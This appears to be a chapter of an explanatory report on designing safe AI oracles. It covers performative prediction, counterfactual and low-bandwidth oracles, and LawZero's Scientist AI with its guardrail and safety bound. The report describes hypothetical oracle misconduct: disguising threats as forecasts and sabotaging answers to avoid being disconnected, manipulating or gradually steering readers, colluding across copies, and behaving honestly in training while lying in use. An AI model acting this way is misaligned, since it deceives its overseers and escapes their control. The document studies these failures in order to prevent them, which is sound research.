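An oracle could also disguise a threat as a forecast. It might tell the hospital that keeping it offline will lead to more deaths next year, then make this true by giving slightly worse answers. Because the statement looks like a warning and may prove accurate, a screening program would let it through and a refusal policy would not apply. The only protection left is an oracle that gains nothing from being connected.

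## Two designs that remove the reward for influencing the reader

An oracle can gain from influencing people even if its only aim is to forecast accurately. Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle how likely a bank is to fail this year, and publishes the answer. If the forecast is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If it is 0.5 or above, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99.

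The oracle can therefore publish either 0.05 or 0.99 and be exactly right. Its expected Brier loss is *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, plus the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability *p*. The gap is zero for both forecasts. An oracle that can't affect the outcome can't change *p*(1 − *p*), but this one can. Its loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 if it keeps depositors calm and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 if it frightens them, so it scores better by causing the failure. If it forecast the fates of 1,000 such banks, the better-scoring policy would bankrupt about 990 of them instead of 50, and its forecasts would still be well calibrated.

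### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo and colleagues named this phenomenon performative prediction in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, defines it as when making a prediction can change reality. According to a review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), it occurs whenever a model's predictions concern people. The review also describes "performative power", which lets a firm steer people towards outcomes that profit the firm. An oracle that a whole country consulted would have a great deal of this power.

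A self-fulfilling prediction, like the bank forecast, becomes more likely to come true because people read it. Other predictions defeat themselves. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that Covid-19 cases will rise, which leads a government to impose social distancing and so prevents the rise. If the government acts whenever the forecast probability of a rise is above 0.5, and its action always works, then no forecast can be correct.

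Ordinary training doesn't directly reward a model for exploiting its influence on outcomes, because developers adjust it to fit past outcomes that it had no part in. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a predictor could still learn to do so. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers might train many versions and keep whichever scores best, or competition between companies might have the same effect. A model trained only on past data might also keep optimizing for a high score after it is deployed and has learned that people act on its forecasts.

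*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early proposal for the Scientist AI that LawZero is now building, acknowledges that even a purely predictive AI may effectively choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to provide. An oracle could therefore have a large effect on the world even without goals in the usual sense.

### Looking for a better score

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies how far a different scoring rule can solve the problem. The paper defines a fixed point as a forecast that matches what the forecaster believes once it has made the forecast. In the paper's version of the bank example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all fixed points. Their Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the score gives the oracle a reason to avoid 60 per cent, but no reason to prefer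 the forecast under which the bank probably survives to the one under which it probably fails.

The best-scoring forecast often isn't a fixed point. Suppose the only accurate forecast for some event is 0.7, and each percentage point that the oracle adds to its report raises the true probability by half a point. Reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21. If the oracle reports 1 instead, the true probability rises to 0.85 and the expected loss falls to 0.15. The report overstates the true probability by 15 points, but it scores better because the event has become easier to predict.

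Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring report is inaccurate, even though exactly one accurate report exists. If the event being forecast has only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, designers can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like. But under such a rule, the penalty for the same mistake must be far larger at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast badly where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case.

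Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) presents a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that his analysis covers only certain ways a forecast can affect the outcome.

They also describe training methods that hold the outcome fixed while the forecast adjusts to it. In the example of the newspaper's bank, a first forecast of 0.3 leads to a failure probability of 0.05, so the forecast moves to 0.05 and stays there. A first forecast of 0.6 leads to a failure probability of 0.99, so the forecast moves to 0.99 and stays there. The oracle no longer has a reason to prefer the bank run, but it may still cause one if its training happens to start with a high forecast.

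*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes asking the oracle for a set of probabilities instead of one, so that it doesn't have to pick among self-fulfilling values. A regulator who received an answer that included both 0.05 and 0.99 would learn that the bank's survival depends on confidence, which is more useful than either number alone. The same answer would be less useful to a depositor deciding whether to withdraw her savings.

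Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the second term of the Brier loss, the gap between the forecast and the true probability. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 would then score equally well if each matched the true probability. But scorers would need at least two outcomes under the same conditions to estimate that probability, and a particular bank fails only once.

### Asking what would happen under each choice

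If a forecast affects the world only by changing what the person asking does, she can request a separate forecast for each thing she might do. A government could ask how many Covid-19 cases there will be with social distancing and how many without. Each forecast can be correct, because neither depends on which policy the government chooses.

But the oracle can still influence the choice. Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that applies to a doctor choosing between two drugs. Drug A cures 50 per cent of patients like hers and drug B cures 25 per cent. If the oracle reports both figures honestly, she prescribes A, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it claims A cures only 20 per cent, she prescribes B, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19 because B's outcome is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie about A, because she doesn't prescribe it.

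Hudson's solution is to ask two oracles and score each by how much better it does than the other. An oracle then gains nothing by steering the doctor towards an easier question, because its rival gets the same question. Suppose she goes by the more favourable forecast for each drug. If one oracle lies about A and the other reports the true 50 per cent, she prescribes A, and the lying oracle's expected loss is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for its rival. Hudson proves that when neither oracle can improve its score by changing only its own reports, the doctor chooses the better drug and both oracles have reported honestly on it.

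The proof assumes that both oracles know the true probabilities. Hudson's experiments used a small artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Competitive training kept models from becoming manipulative and reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. However, the method depends on listing the possible actions in enough detail. If the doctor asks about drug A without specifying the dose, a forecast can still influence how much of it she gives.

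### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Seven years before Hudson's paper, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed cutting the connection between the answer and the outcome in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, it would get the most reward by escaping, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it.

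Its operators could switch it off before anyone read the answer. It would then have no reason to manipulate them, but it would also have no reason to give a useful answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids this with a random event that they call an erasure:

1. The operators ask about something that a machine can later measure, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle writes its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
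3. Usually there is no erasure. The operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. Occasionally there is an erasure, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

If *E* is the erasure, *I*_E is 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, and *S*(*F*, *o*) scores an answer *o* against the true value *F*, then the reward is

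*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*)

The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by its expected score given an erasure. If the random device is secure, the oracle can't change the probability. The score depends on how well the answer predicts a world in which nobody has read it. With a proper scoring rule, the oracle maximizes its expected score by reporting what it expects to happen in that world.

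*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes this as switching between a mode in which people read the answer, so the oracle could influence the world but has no reason to, and one in which it would benefit from influencing the world but nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with causal diagrams in which the real state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward.

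Suppose the newspaper's bank would fail with probability 0.05 if no forecast were published. After an erasure, an answer of 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.0475. An answer of 0.99 has an expected loss of about 0.93, because no depositor has seen it and the bank will probably survive. The oracle therefore reports 0.05, and the bank remains safe when the newspaper publishes this forecast.

The result is less comfortable if depositors are already nervous:

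| Chance of failure if nobody reads a forecast | What the oracle reports | Chance of failure once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the oracle's answer causes a bank run even though the design gives it no incentive to cause one. Operators who know that answers can still influence readers can read the forecast privately and help the bank before telling anyone. The oracle won't warn them that publication is dangerous unless they ask about it in a form that the automatic system can score.

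### Indifference to being read

If the oracle gets zero reward whenever people read its answer, it has no reason to prefer one effect of a read answer over another. It can still care whether people read the answer. If accurate answers earn positive rewards, it would prefer that the answer be erased. If the score is a loss, as with the Brier score, it would prefer that people read the answer, because zero is better than any loss. This preference matters only if the oracle can interfere with the random device.

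Designers could remove the preference with Armstrong's earlier method of utility indifference. When people read the answer, the designers would give the oracle the score it would have expected if the answer had been erased. This compensation has to be a fixed amount that the oracle can't raise by changing its answer.

Indifference caused trouble in the shutdown problem because an indifferent agent behaves as though nobody will ever press the button. Designers want the corresponding behaviour from an oracle, which is to write every answer as though nobody will ever read it.

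The oracle's interest in what happens after people read its answers has to be very close to zero, though. Suppose accuracy scores run from 0 to 1, and training has accidentally left the oracle with a slight interest in those outcomes. If erasures happen 1 per cent of the time, a manipulative answer that would lose 0.9 points of accuracy lowers the average score by only 0.009 points. The manipulation succeeds the other 99 per cent of the time, so it is the better choice for the oracle if success is worth more than about 0.0091 points. Making erasures rarer lets people read more answers, but it also makes the design more sensitive to small mistakes in the oracle's aims.

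### The price of erasing answers

If 1 per cent of answers are erased, 10,000 questions produce about 100 scored answers, and the oracle learns nothing from the other 9,900. A developer who needed a million scored answers would have to ask 100 million questions. Raising the rate to 10 per cent would produce ten times as many scored answers, but one question in ten would then get no reply.

Those people can't just ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if operators put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, the first may anticipate this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. A doctor whose answer is erased therefore has to treat her patient without the oracle's help.

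Scoring also takes time. If a question concerns survival after five years, the score arrives five years later. If operators used one oracle at a time and waited for each erased answer to be scored, collecting 100 scores would take 500 years. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow operators to put many questions into the same erasure event and add up the scores. A batch of 100 questions would provide all its scores after five years, but an erasure would leave all 100 questions unanswered.

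Some questions don't fit the design. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is "will this medical treatment work", which gets a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. A doctor could arrange this for an existing drug by deciding before she asks that she will prescribe it. But if she asks the oracle to invent a drug, somebody has to make and test that drug to score the answer. The answer then affects the world in the one case where the oracle gains from its effects.

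The automatic scoring system must also be safe from manipulation. The oracle's rewards come only from this system, so any incentive it had to influence people becomes an incentive to influence the system. This is another reason to ask the oracle for numbers, because a program that compares two numbers is fairly easy to secure, while a language model that judges essays would be much easier to manipulate.

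Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was erased before anyone read it, the company made a fixed profit. When people read the prediction, the profit became 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were erased, but its predictions stayed wrong when people read them.

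An accurate published forecast for this company would have been 10.5, since 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual oracle gives up this kind of accuracy in exchange for safety. The experiment illustrates the loss of accuracy but isn't evidence about whether the design is safe, because the network was too simple to plan to manipulate anyone.

### Erasing the answer only in the oracle's model

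In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) keeps the idea but moves the erasure into the machine's calculations. He explains counterfactual models with a dice game. One takes an accurate model of the game, changes the red die in the model so that it has a six on every side, and works out what would happen, without anyone having to make such a die.

A counterfactual planning system learns a model of the real world and builds an altered copy. It works out which action would do best in the copy, then takes that action in the real world. In the copy used by Holtman's oracle, nobody reads the answer. In the real world, people can still read every answer.

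The weakness is that the oracle may never have observed the world it is predicting. If a newspaper has published a forecast about every bank for years, the data don't directly show what depositors do without one, so the oracle has to infer it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's version leaves some answers unread and measures what follows.

Holtman's version also requires designers to find the place in the model where the answer reaches people, and to cut every route from there. Defining a box poses a similar problem, because the machine's model of physics might not share the designers' terms. If the designers miss an indirect route that the model represents, such as an operator's assistant who sees the screen, the oracle still has a reason to influence that person. Actually erasing the answer blocks this route too, provided the erasure happens before the answer appears on the screen.

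### The design as ordinary supervised learning

The counterfactual oracle may be a familiar kind of machine learning. Wei Dai equates it with "online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes" in the title of a forum post, which pedrochaves and colleagues list with their wiki entry. In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples whose correct answers they know. "Online" means that new examples keep arriving while people are using the model. Each erasure supplies one new example, and the other questions supply none.

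If this is right, developers already have most of the methods they need, and the important restriction is on which data they use. A counterfactual oracle must learn only from cases in which its predictions couldn't have affected the outcome. A company that retrains its model on everything that happens after launch will break this restriction, because the model's predictions will have affected some of those outcomes.

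Training entirely on old records would meet this condition without erasing anything and would take far fewer resources. But a model might learn to distinguish old questions from new ones. Hudson's worry about models trained on past data applies here, because training would not have determined how such a model behaves once people read its answers. With random erasures, the scored questions are the same kind as the others, so the oracle can't distinguish them. Random erasures still don't guarantee that training produces an oracle whose only goal is its score, which is a problem for every design that relies on rewards.

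### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but only allows the oracle to pick from a list its operators provide. With a list of 1,000 answers, each choice conveys at most about 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That is too little for the oracle to write a threat, a flattering remark or an argument for internet access.

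The operators can check each item on the list in advance, or they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. That length would be hard to estimate for a superhuman persuader, so checking a fixed list seems safer.

One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples is a list of companies, from which the oracle picks the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week, the reward is

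*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1)

Naming the best of 1,000 companies earns 1, naming the worst earns 0, and naming the one that comes 101st earns about 0.9.

This oracle knows that people will read its answer, so its choice can be self-fulfilling. If investors rush to buy whatever it names, it may do best by naming a company whose price they can easily push up. Even a one-bit answer can give it enough influence. Suppose it can say only that the newspaper's bank will fail or that it will survive, and that these answers have the same effect on depositors as the high and low forecasts. "It will fail" would be right 99 per cent of the time and "it will survive" 95 per cent of the time, so an oracle rewarded for being right will choose the first answer and cause the failure.

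Checking the wording of each answer is therefore not enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The bank question fails this test because "it will survive" is the best answer if the oracle says nothing, but "it will fail" is the better answer once people listen to the oracle. A question about which of 200 compounds blocks a certain protein passes, because a forecast doesn't change how the protein behaves.

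The design can also handle questions whose answers are hard to score. To find out which research project is most likely to succeed, operators could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this comparison to be entirely subjective. That makes the design more widely useful, but it also rewards the oracle for choosing projects that *look* successful. The short list limits how the oracle can act on this incentive but doesn't remove it.

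### Steering people over many questions

Answers that are harmless one at a time may be dangerous together. In one argument against oracles, a superintelligence that can say only "yes" or "no" has an aim of its own and knows a procedure that would achieve it. It first answers correctly until people trust it completely. Any procedure can be written as a string of ones and zeros, so the oracle can give people the whole procedure if they ask whether each bit in turn is 1. They then follow it without understanding what it will bring about.

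A hundred answers, each chosen from a list of 1,000, can carry almost 1,000 bits, which is enough for a short message or a very small computer program. But the oracle can't make anyone ask for either one. Operators could forbid such requests, although a user who badly wanted a program might break the rule.

An oracle could also steer its readers without a coded message. Suppose a research council asks it 50 times, over several years, which of two projects to fund. Each answer affects which projects are available to compare next time. An oracle with a long-term aim could guide the council towards it by giving slightly worse advice whenever the choice mattered to that aim. Every answer would be on the permitted list, and none would look suspicious.

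For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that the reward be episodic, meaning that the oracle cares only about the reward for its next answer. It then has no reason to give worse advice today for the sake of something 20 questions later. The argument about yes-or-no answers assumes an oracle that pursues one aim across all its answers, so it shows why the condition is necessary but doesn't refute a design that meets it.

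Resetting the oracle is not enough to meet the condition, because copies with the same long-term aim could still work towards that aim. Operators could also write all their questions in advance, so that no answer influences which question comes next. That would prevent the oracle from guiding an inquiry, but a doctor could not then ask about a test result that the first answer led her to order.

### Deals between oracles

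Dividing a question among several oracles creates another danger. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe operators who believe that messages of up to 5 bits are safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, each oracle does best by answering correctly. If they can check only the complete answer, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit if somebody read it and released them.

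Counterfactual oracles can run into a similar problem. For example, 100 copies might each forecast the fate of a different bank, with a separate random erasure for each forecast. The banks lend to one another, so a panic at most of them would bring down the rest. If every copy forecasts failure, people will read roughly 99 of the forecasts and start a general panic. That panic will also bring down any bank whose forecast was erased before anyone read it, so the copy that made the forecast will score well.

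The copies can coordinate without communicating if each reasons that the others are identical and will decide as it does, like Dave and his simulated copies in the previous section. This reasoning is called superrationality. If all the copies forecast calm, each has an expected loss of 0.0475 after an erasure. If they all forecast failure, and the panic makes failure 99 per cent likely everywhere, the expected loss falls to 0.0099, so they again have the incentive that the erasures were supposed to remove.

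Operators can prevent this case by erasing either all of the batch's forecasts or none of them. When the copies earn a reward, nobody has read any of their forecasts, so there is no panic to predict. With low-bandwidth oracles, operators can settle each reward before asking the next question. Neither precaution covers oracles that belong to other companies. A hospital may have to wait five years to score an erased answer, while people continue to read the answers of those other oracles.

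In the title of another forum post, Armstrong suggests a remedy inside the oracle, which is to "reject all deals" and break superrationality "with superrationality". If identical copies reason alike, a copy disposed to refuse deals can expect the others to refuse too, so cooperation never starts. But it is hard to specify what counts as a deal. The copies in the bank example make no offers or promises. Each accurately forecasts what the others' answers will cause.

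## Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

The designs in the previous section start with an oracle that may want to escape, and arrange its rewards so that escaping would gain it nothing. LawZero hopes to train a system that has no such wants. Bengio and colleagues describe earlier oracle research as an effort to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They would instead train the boxed AI so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. The core of their system, called Scientist AI, is a predictor, a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

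Bengio and others made the proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, published in February 2025. A formal argument for its safety followed in June 2026 and was revised in July. According to that argument, unintended goals come from training models to imitate human writing and rewarding them for answers that people approve of, both of which earlier sections described.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that building honesty into an AI would also make it safe. The 2026 paper uses "honest" in a narrow sense, to mean that the predictor's answers depend on its data and starting assumptions, and never on the effects those answers would have.

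### Recording who said what

Before training, a program would turn every text into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would become factual records. Everything else, including text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", would become a record that a particular source said it, and when and where. The Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would enter the data only as something the society's website said in 2025.

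The predictor then has to work out which claims are true. Whenever a record states that someone claimed *x*, the training procedure has to consider "*x* is true" as part of the explanation. Suppose a drug is as likely as not to damage the liver. Its manufacturer calls it safe, which it would do with probability 0.95 if the drug were safe and 0.9 if it weren't. A medical journal reports liver damage, which it would do with probability 0.8 if the damage were real and 0.1 if it weren't. If the two sources reached their statements independently, the odds that the drug damages the liver are

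(0.9 / 0.95) × (0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 7.6

to 1, or about 88 per cent. The manufacturer's claim hardly matters, because the company would probably have said the same thing either way.

This is Bayes' rule, and the probability it gives after accounting for all the data is the posterior. The predictor's estimate of the posterior for a statement *y* in a context *x* is *Q*(*y* | *x*). Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over everything people have written, so a second component, the Explainer, generates a few statements that might be relevant to the question, such as "the liver breaks this drug down". The predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over several sets of them. Users can also read these statements as an explanation of the answer.

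The predictor could learn to use "*x* is true" to mean "people would say *x*", which would make it the kind of human simulator described in the section on truthful answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact can explain many records at once, such as reports written in different languages by authors who never met, and laboratory measurements that agree with those reports. A predictor with the wrong meaning of "true" would need a more complicated explanation. This argument is persuasive where people make different mistakes, but less so where a whole profession makes the same one. If every textbook repeats an error, "doctors believe *x*" explains the textbooks just as well as "*x* is true" does.

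The paper presents this as an assumption for others to test. For example, they could check whether the predictor gives the same answer when a question is translated, or whether it gives different answers when asked if a drug is safe and if experts would call it safe. The paper claims to solve only part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network may hold beliefs that it can't express in words.

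The rewriting program doesn't exist yet. The paper specifies what it must achieve but gives no algorithm, and the distinction between facts and claims is still unclear. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* includes "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its examples of factual statements, while the paper treats published scientific theories as claims. Whoever makes this distinction decides which statements the predictor must treat as true. Developers also couldn't start from an existing language model, because it would already have learned from text that doesn't label facts and claims.

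### Training that ignores the effects of answers

LawZero illustrates the remaining problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. Even with correctly labelled data, a predictor could similarly learn to influence outcomes if its training rewarded it for forecasts that came true after people had read them.

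LawZero's main safeguard against this is consequence invariance, which means that no training signal depends on what the system's answers bring about. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of records, and nothing that happens once it is in use affects its training. This rules out training on users' approval, as well as releasing several versions of the predictor and keeping whichever proves most accurate. Under a strict reading, a company can't even drop a version because customers disliked its answers.

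The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, because these effects are facts about the world. Developers may also record what happened after an answer was released and use it in a later training run. The counterfactual oracle had a stricter rule and learned only from cases that its answers couldn't have affected. Scientist AI can also learn from cases that its answers may have affected, as long as it treats each released answer as one of the causes of what followed.

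Bengio and colleagues also give an exact definition. Imagine exchanging possible futures that were equally likely beforehand, while leaving the past unchanged. If σ is such an exchange, a predictor is consequence-invariant when

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every question it can answer. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its exchanged counterpart alike.

In one example, a counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance that it moves right equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the counter to 10 by repeatedly forecasting a high chance of a move right, without ever being wrong. But exchanging left and right turns 10 into −10, so an invariant predictor can't favour 10 over −10.

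A predictor that always pushed the counter back to 0 would pass the test, because exchanging left and right leaves 0 where it is. The definition therefore rules out preferences only between futures that some exchange can swap. The paper leaves open how many harmful outcomes in the real world are like 10 and how many are like 0. A partly trained predictor will also break the rule through ordinary errors, so the paper requires only the training to be invariant.

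### Choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts

A program around the predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, decides what to release. If an answer could affect its own accuracy, the scaffold looks for a value *q* that satisfies

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(answer = *q*))

"do(answer = *q*)" means that the system releases the answer *q*. The released forecast must be one that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of releasing it.

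For the newspaper's bank in the previous section, both 0.05 and 0.99 meet this condition. The scaffold chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as choosing the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. With that rule, it would publish 0.05 and the bank would probably survive, even if depositors were so nervous that the counterfactual oracle's honest forecast of 0.60 would have started a run.

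As critics of oracles expected, Scientist AI needs a value judgement here. People write it into the scaffold, where others can read it and object to it, so the predictor doesn't have to learn it.

Sometimes no forecast meets the condition, as with the government in the previous section that prevents a rise in Covid-19 cases whenever the forecast is above 0.5. Suppose that cases would otherwise rise with probability 0.9. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could then release the forecast with the smallest error. Here that is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 and leads the government to do nothing about a probable rise. Withholding the forecast and explaining the problem would be much more useful.

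### Withholding a dangerous answer

The scaffold also uses the predictor as a guardrail against a harmful event *H* that the designers choose. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of *H* with and without releasing it. The scaffold then converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of *H* by at least a chosen limit, α, the system returns "no prediction".

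In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor assigns a probability of 0.55 to the steps working and 0.3 to harm resulting if the user is given that answer. If the risk without an answer were 1 in 1,000, answering would raise the log-odds of harm by about 6.1. With α set at 0.5, for example, the system would withhold the answer. If answering a question about an ordinary drug raised the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 0.1, and the system would answer.

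Using log-odds makes the guardrail strict about small risks and lenient about large ones. If the chance of harm were 50 per cent, an answer that raised it to 60 per cent would score only about 0.41 and get through. Small increases can also build up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.01, and the effects added together, the odds of harm would be about 22,000 times higher. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, *A*_safe, for the whole period of use. They don't prove that even a perfect predictor would stay within it, so developers have to check this for each use.

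The guardrail treats silence as the safe choice, but silence may not be safe when a doctor's patient is dying. Designers also have to define *H*. The paper concedes that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own, but adds that *H* needn't be perfect here because it doesn't influence what the predictor learns. This is an advantage over an agent that might search for loopholes in *H*, though much of it disappears if the guardrail has to check such an agent's proposals.

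### The safety bound

The guardrail depends on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so it is useless if those estimates are dishonest. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*_safe relative to a system that never answers. They ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor.

They sort all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal posterior. Two quantities determine the result:

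- ***R*_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- ***C*_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training can't exceed this product, so the average across bands can't exceed it either.

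To take invented numbers, if one predictor in a trillion (10⁻¹²) is dangerous at the start and training multiplies that share by at most 10,000 (10⁴), the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million. But if training can multiply the share by 10¹², the bound is 1, which provides no information because every probability is at most 1. The theorem's usefulness depends entirely on the initial share and the maximum multiplier, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute either in practice.

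Sorting predictors into bands by loss allows a dangerous predictor to be compared with others that are about equally accurate. Without sorting, dangerous predictors would look rare simply because nearly all random networks produce nonsense and competent predictors of any kind are rare.

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The argument for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, each with 100 critical moments in their conversations. To allow this harm, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments in the dangerous direction. If each error occurred in 1 per cent of predictors, independently of the others, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

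Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because it treats the errors as independent. A predictor that had learned one wrong rule, such as "agreeing with a distressed person is harmless", could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If 1 per cent of predictors had learned that rule, the dangerous share would be about 1 per cent. Current models already flatter people across many conversations, so errors with a common cause are plausible.

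An appendix to the paper gives a more detailed bound that makes this weakness easier to locate. Within a band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most

exp(*K* + *K*_μ + ln *N* − *d*Ψ)

Here *N* is the number of patterns of error that would cause harm, *K*_μ measures how far the random starting point favours them, and *K* measures how far training then favours them. The last term, *d*Ψ, represents rarity. In it, *d* is roughly the number of independent ways predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how strongly this variety makes harmful coordination unlikely. If the first three terms added up to 20 and *d*Ψ were 50, the share would be at most about 10⁻¹³, but if *d*Ψ were also 20, the bound would be 1.

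Bengio and colleagues expect the last term to dominate because *d* may be astronomically large. They acknowledge that this term could collapse if harmful errors lie in directions along which a network can change greatly with little effect on its loss. An example might be a single wrong rule about a subject that rarely comes up in training.

A similar dispute concerns AIs that scheme, meaning that they behave well in training in order to pursue other aims later. Some people argue that training will probably produce a schemer because so many possible schemers would do well in training. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* says that such counting arguments provide almost no evidence. Its objection also applies to LawZero's argument, which the essay doesn't discuss and which uses counting to reach the opposite conclusion. Training doesn't pick a network at random from those that score well,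 so counting them is little help in predicting which one it will produce. LawZero's bound at least includes a term for this, *C*_bad, but much of the argument then depends on that term.

### Whether training leaves them rare

Bengio and colleagues expect *C*_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training doesn't reward a predictor for causing harm or any other effect. Training could produce one of the few dangerous predictors only by accident, if some feature that improved accuracy also tended to make a predictor dangerous.

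The most worrying candidate for such a feature is planning. Much of the data describes the behaviour of people who plan, and a network that can plan might predict them better than one that relies on simpler patterns. Training would then favour networks with a planner inside, and some of those planners might have aims of their own, even though training rewarded only their ability to plan. However, developers fit the predictor to past observations, and a model can represent other people's plans without pursuing any.

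In response to this worry, the paper argues that a hidden planner would have to show up in the explanations or keep giving wrong answers about harm. Wrong answers increase the loss, and the paper requires a substantial share of the training questions to be about harm. But a planner could avoid this penalty by answering honestly whenever a question looked like training and lying only in real use. Its loss would then match an honest predictor's, and the only protection left would be that such planners are rare.

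Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing predictors with similar losses to check whether anything visible to the training process, such as the size of the network's adjustments, helps to identify the dangerous ones. If it does, *C*_bad may be large. They also suggest searching a narrow band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would disprove a claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the share of dangerous predictors was below 10⁻¹², researchers would need about 3 trillion random samples without a dangerous one. Random networks almost never land in the accurate bands, so even collecting the samples would take special methods.

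The paper reports no experiments, and a search found no later ones. A smaller first step would be to train an existing language model further on labelled records and see whether it becomes more honest. The paper mentions this as possible evidence for the approach, although the resulting model wouldn't be a true Scientist AI.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The main theorem doesn't establish this, because its bound is the same for accurate and inaccurate predictors. A simpler result in an appendix gives the claim some support by showing that the predictor approaches the ideal posterior as training continues, so it becomes safe if the posterior's guarded answers are safe. This result doesn't require *C*_bad to be small, but it describes a limit that no real training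 run reaches.

### Criticism of the wider design

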